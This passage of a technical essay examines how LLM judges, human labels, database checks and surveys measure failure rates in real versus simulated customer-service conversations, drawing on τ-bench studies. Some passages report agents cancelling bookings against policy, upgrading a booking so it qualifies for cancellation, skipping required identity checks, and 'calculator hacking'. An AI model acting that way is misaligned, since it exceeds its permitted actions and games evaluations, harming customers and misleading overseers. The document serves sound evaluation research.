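A developer who has paid for human labels on real conversations will naturally want to use them for the simulated ones too. This is attractive because, according to the equations of Shen and colleagues, 1,000 human labels would be worth about 3,000 labels instead of 1,250 if the shop knew its judge's error rates exactly.

But using one side's error rates to correct the other assumes that the judge errs equally on both, which the developer needs to check. In the hidden-gap case from earlier, extra false alarms on the simulated side gave both sides a judged rate of 40 per 100,000, although the true rates were 40 for real data and 10 for simulated data. The table shows the results of applying the Rogan–Gladen estimator to this case with each set of error rates.

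| Per 100,000 conversations | Judged rate | Corrected with the real side's error rates | Corrected with the side's own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real side | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Simulated side | 40 | 40 | 10 |

With borrowed error rates, the corrected figures match perfectly, but the simulation is still wrong by a factor of four. The developer would be worse off than before, because human labels would now appear to support the match. PPI has the same problem. The average gap is zero on the real side and −30 per 100,000 on the simulated side, so using the real-side gap for both would leave both rates at 40 per 100,000.

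Correcting each side separately also introduces error on both sides. If the shop labels 1,000 conversations on each side and uses PPI++, the difference between the corrected rates has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the true failure rate were 1% in the real data and 0.5% in the simulation, the difference would often go undetected.

### Reading only the flagged conversations

Checking only the conversations the judge flagged takes much less work. In the 40-versus-10 example, the judge with 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05% flags about 70 of 100,000 real conversations and 55 of 100,000 simulated ones. At seven minutes each, people could read all 125 in about 15 hours. They would confirm 20 failures on the real side and 5 on the simulated side, which restores the true ratio of four.

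This is an excellent result for two days' work, but it depends on the judge having the same recall on real and simulated data. Labeling the flagged conversations measures the judge's precision, but not how many failures it missed. People would confirm the same 20 and 5 failures whether the judge had missed another 20 real ones or another 2,000.

The developer also can't review flags on only one side, because precision depends on how common failures are. Here, precision is 29% on the real side and 9% on the simulated side, even though the judge's error rates are the same on both.

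### What it costs to find a miss

To find missed failures, people have to read conversations that the judge passed. Suppose the judge misses a kind of failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations. The chance of seeing at least one in *n* randomly chosen conversations is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, and for this to reach 95%,

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000.

Reading about 30,000 conversations at seven minutes each would take about 3,500 hours and would probably turn up about three missed failures. If people found none, the developer could conclude only that missed failures probably occur fewer than 10 times per 100,000 conversations. Skipping the conversations the judge flagged would save almost no time, because the judge passes more than 99.9% of conversations. Comparing real and simulated data would require the same amount of reading for the second dataset.

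Stratified sampling can reduce the number of conversations a developer has to read to measure a failure rate. The developer divides the conversations into groups, reads a larger share of the conversations in groups that are likely to contain failures, and weights each finding by how many conversations it represents.

Suppose the furniture shop has people read all 159 flagged real conversations, and they confirm 60 failures. The shop then runs a rubric that flags conversations much more readily on the rest. This flags 500 more conversations, which contain 30 of the 40 missed failures, and people read all of them. The remaining 9,341 conversations contain the other 10 failures. People read a random 500 of these, so each failure they find there counts as about 19. In total they read 1,159 conversations, and the estimated number of failures would have a standard error of about 13. To get the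 same standard error from randomly chosen conversations alone, the shop would have to read about 3,600.

The weak point is the last group. More than half the time, the 500 conversations people read from it would include no failures, so the estimate would be 90, with no sign that anything was missing. A blind spot that both rubrics share would also be in this group, and finding it would take about as much reading as it would with random sampling.

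Developers may also want to stop collecting human labels once the answer seems clear, but ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable if developers decide when to stop based on the results. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method that uses the judge's labels to choose which items people label, and its confidence intervals remain valid whenever the developer stops.

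### Planted failures

A developer can have people write conversations that contain a rare failure instead of searching 30,000 transcripts for examples. If the judge flags 60 of 100 written conversations, its recall on those conversations is 60%.

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, used planted failures while trying to stop its judges from raising false alarms. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report that the company's judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and that a second LLM judge did not corroborate 94% of those failures. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day.

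The company had 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a pupil's distress or giving away too many answers. For each judge, the team chose the best model and how many times to run it, up to five. The judge now reports a failure only if every run finds one. The team also made most of the rubrics more lenient, for example by telling a judge to pass anything that is a matter of opinion, or to ignore a fault unless it dominates the reply.

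They measured the effect on two synthetic datasets. The first had 2,482 difficult but mostly acceptable cases. Flags on these fell from 4,002 to 88, and precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. The second had 570 egregious planted failures. Before the changes, the 21 judges each caught between 73% and 100% of the failures meant for them, and afterwards they all caught 100%.

The planted failures helped the team reject one proposed rubric, which passed a reply that answered a pupil's academic question but ignored the message "I can't take this anymore, everything is falling apart". Without the planted case, the team might have seen only that the rubric produced fewer flags.

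The precision figures might be worse on new cases, because the team had adjusted the judges on the same 2,482 cases. The original precision may also have been higher than 0.6%, because the team had dismissed some of the original 4,002 flags using fixed rules, whereas people checked all 88 later ones.

Perfect recall on egregious failures is little evidence of good recall on subtler ones. The team dropped planted cases that reviewers considered borderline and those on which people and LLM judges disagreed, so the set excluded the failures that a judge is most likely to miss. Even for egregious failures, the team tested some judges on only 12 cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a recall as low as 73.5%.

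The changes could also have reduced recall on subtle failures without affecting the planted set. Suppose a single run catches 99.9% of egregious failures and 60% of subtle ones. If five runs were independent and all had to agree, they would catch 99.5% of the egregious failures but only 8% of the subtle ones. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual drop would be smaller, but it can't be measured from the planted failures. Rohlfs and colleagues say that their figure is not an estimate of recall in actual use. They accept this risk because the judges help analysts decide what to fix, while a separate system moderates live conversations.

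Planted failures could help more directly with a same-judge comparison. The furniture shop could insert the same 300 false claims into real and simulated conversations and check whether the judge catches the same share in both. If recall was around 60%, the shop could probably detect a gap of ten percentage points. This would test whether the surrounding conversation affects the judge, but not whether the bot's own false claims are as easy to catch as the ones the shop wrote.

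### When people make mistakes

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. When failures are rare, even a careful reader's mistakes can distort the result. Suppose the furniture shop's reader finds all 100 failures in the 10,000 real conversations but also wrongly marks about 50 of the others (0.5%) as failures. The judge correctly passes nearly all of those 50, but they now count as misses. Its measured recall falls from 60% to about 40%, and the corrected failure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%.

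*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes the general problem that error rates measured against human labels reflect the judge's agreement with the annotator. If the annotator's error rates are known, the developer can correct for them, but only by assuming that the annotator and the judge make mistakes independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle failures, the judge's recall will look too high.

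Human readers miss many defects. Two annotators read the same 80 conversations from the ordering bot. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they both flagged 8 of the same conversations. They agreed on 90% of the conversations (kappa 0.61). In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator found a real defect that the other missed.

High raw agreement between people can be as misleading as high agreement with a judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had people repeat the labelling from a range of earlier studies. In four of these, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and the coders agreed more than 85% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was below 0.45. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) adds that combining several people's ratings into one label conceals their disagreements, and often makes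 LLM judges appear to match or surpass people on the items where people disagree.

Having several people label the same items helps reveal their mistakes, but it leaves fewer labels for new items. With little overlap, it is hard to tell whose labels to trust. *BayesJudge* (2026) tried to infer individual raters' error patterns from summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. When it used only one expert and one crowdworker, the error patterns it inferred for the two were barely distinguishable.

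### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

The overlap between the two annotators' findings can be used to estimate how many defects both missed. The second annotator found 8 of the first one's 15 defects, or 53%. If the second annotator finds 53% of all defects, and found 9 in total, then there are about 17. Together the two found 16, so they would have missed only one.

This works only if the annotators miss defects independently of each other. If there were ten more defects that neither could recognise, the overlap would be the same and the calculation would still give 17, although the true number would be 27.

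Statisticians have used more elaborate versions of this idea since 1979, when Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement among raters. The method would be convenient for a developer, who could use several LLM judges and no human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses several imperfect labels in this way to correct a statistical analysis. It assumes that the labellers' errors are independent once the true label and other recorded features of the text are known, and warns that shared training data or a common prompt may violate this assumption.

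The violation can be serious. If three judges make identical mistakes in the 40-versus-10 example, all three flag the same 70 real conversations, of which 20 contain failures, and the same 55 simulated ones, of which 5 do. Under the assumption of independence, by far the best explanation for their complete agreement is that all three are perfect, so the method would accept 70 and 55 as the true rates. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that correlated errors can even reverse which label such a method rates as most likely to be correct.

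*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption of independence completely. Without it, agreement among any number of models can't establish their accuracy. The true rate can only be narrowed to a range, using limits on recall and the false-positive rate that must come from another source, such as human labels. With 1,000 labels, the furniture shop could place recall between 42% and 74% and the false-positive rate between 0.7% and 1.5%. Under those limits, a judged rate of 1.59% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 2%.

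## Comparisons that do not rely on an LLM judge

Developers can also compare real and simulated conversations by counting words, checking what changed in a database or asking users what they thought. These methods have their own errors, but most differ from an LLM judge's. If they show a gap between the real and simulated conversations where the judge shows none, the judge's errors may be masking it.

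### People in place of simulated customers

Much of the evidence comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), because it scores conversations without an LLM judge. For each task, *τ-bench* specifies how the shop's or airline's database should look at the end. A program compares the actual database with that target and, for some tasks, also checks that the agent's replies contain certain text.

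Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. It did better with most general-purpose models than with people, probably because the models were easier customers. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Polite words such as "please" appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15% of people's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and postcode when asked for details and needed eight messages, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and needed three.

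These counts come from word lists, pattern matching and the database check, but an LLM judge helped select the human conversations. GPT-5 scored each participant on how well they had played the role and whether their survey answers seemed authentic, and the researchers kept only those who passed. In a test on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher would have kept. If it tends to reject terse or careless participants, the remaining participants will resemble simulated customers more than people in general do.

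### How the index works

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts describe behaviour. If a behaviour has a rate of *M* among simulated customers and *H* among people, its score is

100 × 2·min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*),

which is 100 when the rates are equal. GPT-4o's 1% of short messages against 29% scores about 7. The fifth part compares the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people, across five levels of task difficulty, and subtracts the average gap in percentage points from 100. The sixth measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match the participants' ratings. The index is the plain average of the six.

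The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of participants with one another.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 42.3 |
| How much information each message gives | 97.9 | 86.6 | 11.3 |
| Asking for and giving clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 13.5 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 5.9 |
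| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 23.1 |
| Task success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 3.8 |

Style accounts for more than 40% of the total gap and task success for only 4%, partly because style is scored on relative differences and task success on absolute ones. A simulator that is polite twice as often as people loses 33 points on that behaviour, whether the rates are 2% and 1% or 40% and 20%. If the agent succeeded 40% of the time with simulated customers and 20% with people, the simulator would lose only 20 points.

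A developer who wants to forecast success rates should therefore look at that part alone. GPT-4o did slightly better on it than DeepSeek-V3.1, but the difference was smaller than the variation between groups of participants, and GPT-4o's overall index was only 71.2. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) likewise found that the ranking of simulators depends on the measure used.

Word lists can also miss the same thing in both real and simulated data. One participant, whose agent kept opening the wrong booking, repeated "Wrong reservation". A search for words like "frustrated" or "ugh" would miss this, though a person would probably recognise it as irritation. The count of reactions to errors also covers every customer message, whether or not the agent had just made an error.

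### Errors that cancel in the average

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on the retail half of τ-bench, first changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. No judge was involved, so the 8.9-point difference came from the simulated customers and chance.

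They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. To choose these, they had run each task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks at each level of success, from none of five runs to all five. This set the agent's average success rate in simulation at 50% by design. With US participants the rate was 45.2%, so the simulation looks like a fairly good forecast.

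For some groups of tasks, the errors were much larger than the average suggests. The simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, its success rate with those participants was only 39.0%.

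Part of the first error may be due to chance. An agent with a long-run success rate of 30% on a task will fail it five times in a row about one time in six, so some tasks may have been labelled "impossible" through bad luck. The researchers compared people with the same five runs they had used to sort the tasks. Fresh runs would have shown how much of the gap was luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the second error. The agent averaged 68% over all retail tasks with the same simulator, so its success rate on fresh runs would, if anything, have tended to rise. But with three tasks per level, one unusual task could change the results a lot.

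The simulation also matched some groups better than others. The average gap across difficulty levels was 11.7 points for white US participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. For younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the gap ranged from 15.6 to 18.9.

Seshadri and colleagues used a program to compare the agent's actions with the correct ones and record whether an action was missing, unnecessary or wrong in its details. The researchers themselves read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, and decided who was to blame. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with human customers. They blamed the customer alone for 40% and 62%, respectively.

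The second method uses human readers instead of an LLM judge, but the same judges still score both real and simulated conversations. The share of messages with polite phrases was twice as high for simulated customers as for real ones, so the readers could often have guessed which conversations were simulated. The readers may also have been quicker to blame a person who forgot an instruction than an agent that failed to ask about it.

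Simulated users can mislead outside customer service too. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, replaced each participant with a simulated user. The simulated users' results were better than the human participants' and correlated only weakly with them.

### One set of conversations, several scores

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) generated 2,160 conversations in τ²-bench's airline and retail settings and compared the database check with a GPT-4.1-mini judge that read the transcript. When the judge scored the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of conversations.

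In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that had failed the database check. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed the check, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that passed it. If the database check was right, the judge's recall for failures was 7.7% and its false-positive rate was 1.5%. If those rates were the same on real and simulated data, using this judge to compare the two would show only about 6% of any true difference in failure rates.

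The database check is sometimes wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 of the conversations, without seeing any of the scores. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels matched the database check 82% of the time and the judge 58% of the time.

The study also tested a simple rule. The benchmark records whether each task should lead to a change in the database, and the rule checks whether one occurred. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. The rule caught all 11, while the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on whether it was given the policy and the full transcript.

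The rule gets that perfect score by definition, because Im counted a change as forbidden if the annotators thought it wrong and the benchmark expected no change, and the rule flags every change the benchmark did not expect. A fairer test is the 53 conversations where the annotators disagreed, for whatever reason, with the agent's decision about changing data. The table also shows how often each method failed the 55 conversations that were entirely correct. All the judges here saw full transcripts.

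| Method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Database check | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The stronger judge caught more wrong decisions than the rule, but it also raised more false alarms. When its prompt included the policy document, it marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

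### What a rule can decide

A rule works well when the failure is visible in a record and someone can say in advance what the record should contain. Of the 29 wrong decisions that Im's rule missed, 25 were changes that the task required but that the agent made at the wrong time or with the wrong content. A database check can catch wrong content, but only if someone specifies the whole correct outcome for each task. That is feasible for a benchmark but rarely for actual conversations, where nobody knows beforehand what the customer will ask for.

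A rule can partly handle the furniture shop's problem. A program can reliably check whether the order system recorded a cancellation, but it can't easily detect whether the bot's reply claimed one, because there are many ways to word such a claim. The shop could count replies that contain "cancelled" when the record shows no cancellation. This would catch some false claims, but it would also wrongly flag sentences like "I haven't cancelled anything yet". If the order system sometimes fails to log a change, the rule will raise the same false alarms as the judge.

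Where a rule applies, it can reveal large differences. Without extra safeguards, Im's agents made unexpected changes in 58 of 300 airline conversations (19.3%) and 2 of 240 retail ones (0.8%). If a judge missed ten of every eleven such changes in both settings, the rates at which it flagged them would differ by less than two percentage points.

### What database checks miss

A database check tests the final state and mostly ignores how the agent got there. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline agent that upgraded a booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. The agent never checked whether the customer had already flown, but the benchmark gave it full credit because the task called for a cancellation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that none of the retail scoring criteria checks whether the agent verified the customer's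 identity at the right point.

Skipped checks like these are common. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), among conversations that the benchmark had passed, a standard agent skipped a required check before 25.4% of its airline changes and 47.6% of its retail changes. If an agent skipped such checks more often with real customers than with simulated ones, the database check would not show the difference.

Some checks are also easy to pass. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the right outcome in those tasks is an unchanged database.

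The target outcomes are human judgements too, and some are debatable. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the benchmark's next version, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Two tasks depend on the same policy clause, but τ³-bench allows a workaround in one and not in the other.

### What surveys miss

Zhou and colleagues asked participants after each conversation whether the agent had completed their task. Participants reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, and reported failure or only partial success in 33% of those that passed. Refusals probably account for part of the mismatch, because an agent that correctly refuses a request passes the check but leaves the customer without what they wanted. Participants' ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were also nearly the same whether a conversation passed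 or failed.

User ratings are a better measure than a database check of whether an agent was tiresome to deal with, but users can't report harm they don't notice. In one of Im's conversations, a simulated customer asked to cancel a booking, the agent cancelled it against the airline's policy, and the conversation ended politely. A real customer would probably have given the agent full marks, and the airline would have borne the cost. A customer who is wrongly promised a refund may also rate the agent highly that day and discover the problem a week later.

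Surveys have a more basic problem when comparing real and simulated data, because there is no person to survey on the simulated side. A language model can fill in the survey, but then the developer is relying on an LLM judge again. When GPT-5.1 rated people's conversations with the agent, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did, on a scale with only three options. It also gave higher scores for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower scores for task completion.

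Simulated users can be just as undemanding. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a user who wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. The simulated version was about equally pleased with an agent that delivered the files and one that delivered only prompts for making them.

### The same comparison with and without a judge

Scoring the same real and simulated conversations with and without a judge would directly test the judge's contribution. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) did this at the telecoms company Orange in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, but they measured how realistic and coherent the conversations were, not how often the assistant failed.

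The researchers trained small models on real technical-support chats and had each model write whole conversations, playing both customer and assistant. GPT-4o-mini did the same without the extra training. GPT-4o-mini then rated the customers' coherence from 0 to 5. Sixteen volunteers, who didn't know which conversations were real, compared pairs for coherence and realism. The researchers turned 333 of their votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a higher number means more wins. Finally, they trained a separate classifier for each model to tell its conversations from real ones.

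| Conversations | Judge, coherence | People, coherence | People, realism | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 4.52 | 1056 | 1111 | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.82 | 1064 | 1103 | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.77 | 944 | 992 | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 4.43 | 897 | 947 | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.98 | 1036 | 845 | 100% |

The judge rated GPT-4o-mini's simulated customers the most coherent, above real customers, while people found GPT-4o-mini's conversations the least realistic. The researchers suggest self-preference as a possible reason. But coherence and realism are different qualities, and people also considered GPT-4o-mini's customers fairly coherent.

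Llama provides a cleaner test because the judge can't have been favouring its own writing. The judge rated the customers simulated by Llama as more coherent than real ones, while volunteers rated them as clearly less coherent. Some of this disagreement may come from the real chats, in which the company had replaced names and addresses, sometimes awkwardly. The volunteers had been warned about this, but the judge's published instructions don't mention it.

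The classifiers had the opposite weakness. They could tell Qwen's conversations from real ones almost perfectly, although people could hardly do so. A classifier may be detecting habits of wording that don't affect how the assistant performs. Even so, the classifiers' success is a reason for caution about OpenAI's discriminator test on coding sessions, because a classifier trained for that task might have found differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

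*MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones using both LLM judges and vocabulary statistics. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 read a real and a simulated conversation and picked the user who sounded more human. On two of the four datasets, it chose users simulated by Gemini 2.5 Pro or by Claude Sonnet 4 itself over the real people more often than not. On one of those two datasets, the vocabulary statistics showed that every general-purpose model used less varied words than people did.

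The choice of judge also changed the result. When GPT-4o played the user, the GPT-4o and GPT-5 judges tended to prefer the simulated users, while the Claude and Gemini judges were neutral or preferred the real ones.

Judges can do better with a suitable rubric. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a judge scoring how much messages resembled a user's writing rated the real message above a simulated version in 63% of pairs and below it in 12%. When the researchers adjusted a model's internal activations to make its messages more like a user's, both people and the judge gave the adjusted messages higher scores. But compared with people, the judge understated the average increase on one aspect of style (0.48 points against 1.14) and overstated it on another (2.42 against 1.60).

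### Replayed conversations

Most of these studies concern simulated users, and many concern agents that carry out tasks. They don't show that OpenAI's forecasts are wrong, because an overly polite simulated customer can't distort a forecast based on real users' messages.

In *SWE-Together* (2026), annotators who saw pairs of coding sessions mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

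Differences may be smaller when less of the conversation is artificial. When Veyret and colleagues replaced single customer messages in real conversations, their best type of classifier identified 64% to 93% of messages correctly, depending on the model, compared with at least 97.7% for whole conversations. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) also starts from real conversations, but it compares what users write next, which a replay doesn't generate.

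Methods without a judge could test some of OpenAI's forecasts. For calculator hacking, a program could probably count how often the model sent arithmetic to its browser in simulated and real replies. If the two counts also differed by a factor of about 21, the simulation would be the cause, not the judge. If they were similar, the judge would be the more likely cause. Fabricated facts would be much harder to check this way, because the program would have to compare each reply with the chain of thought.
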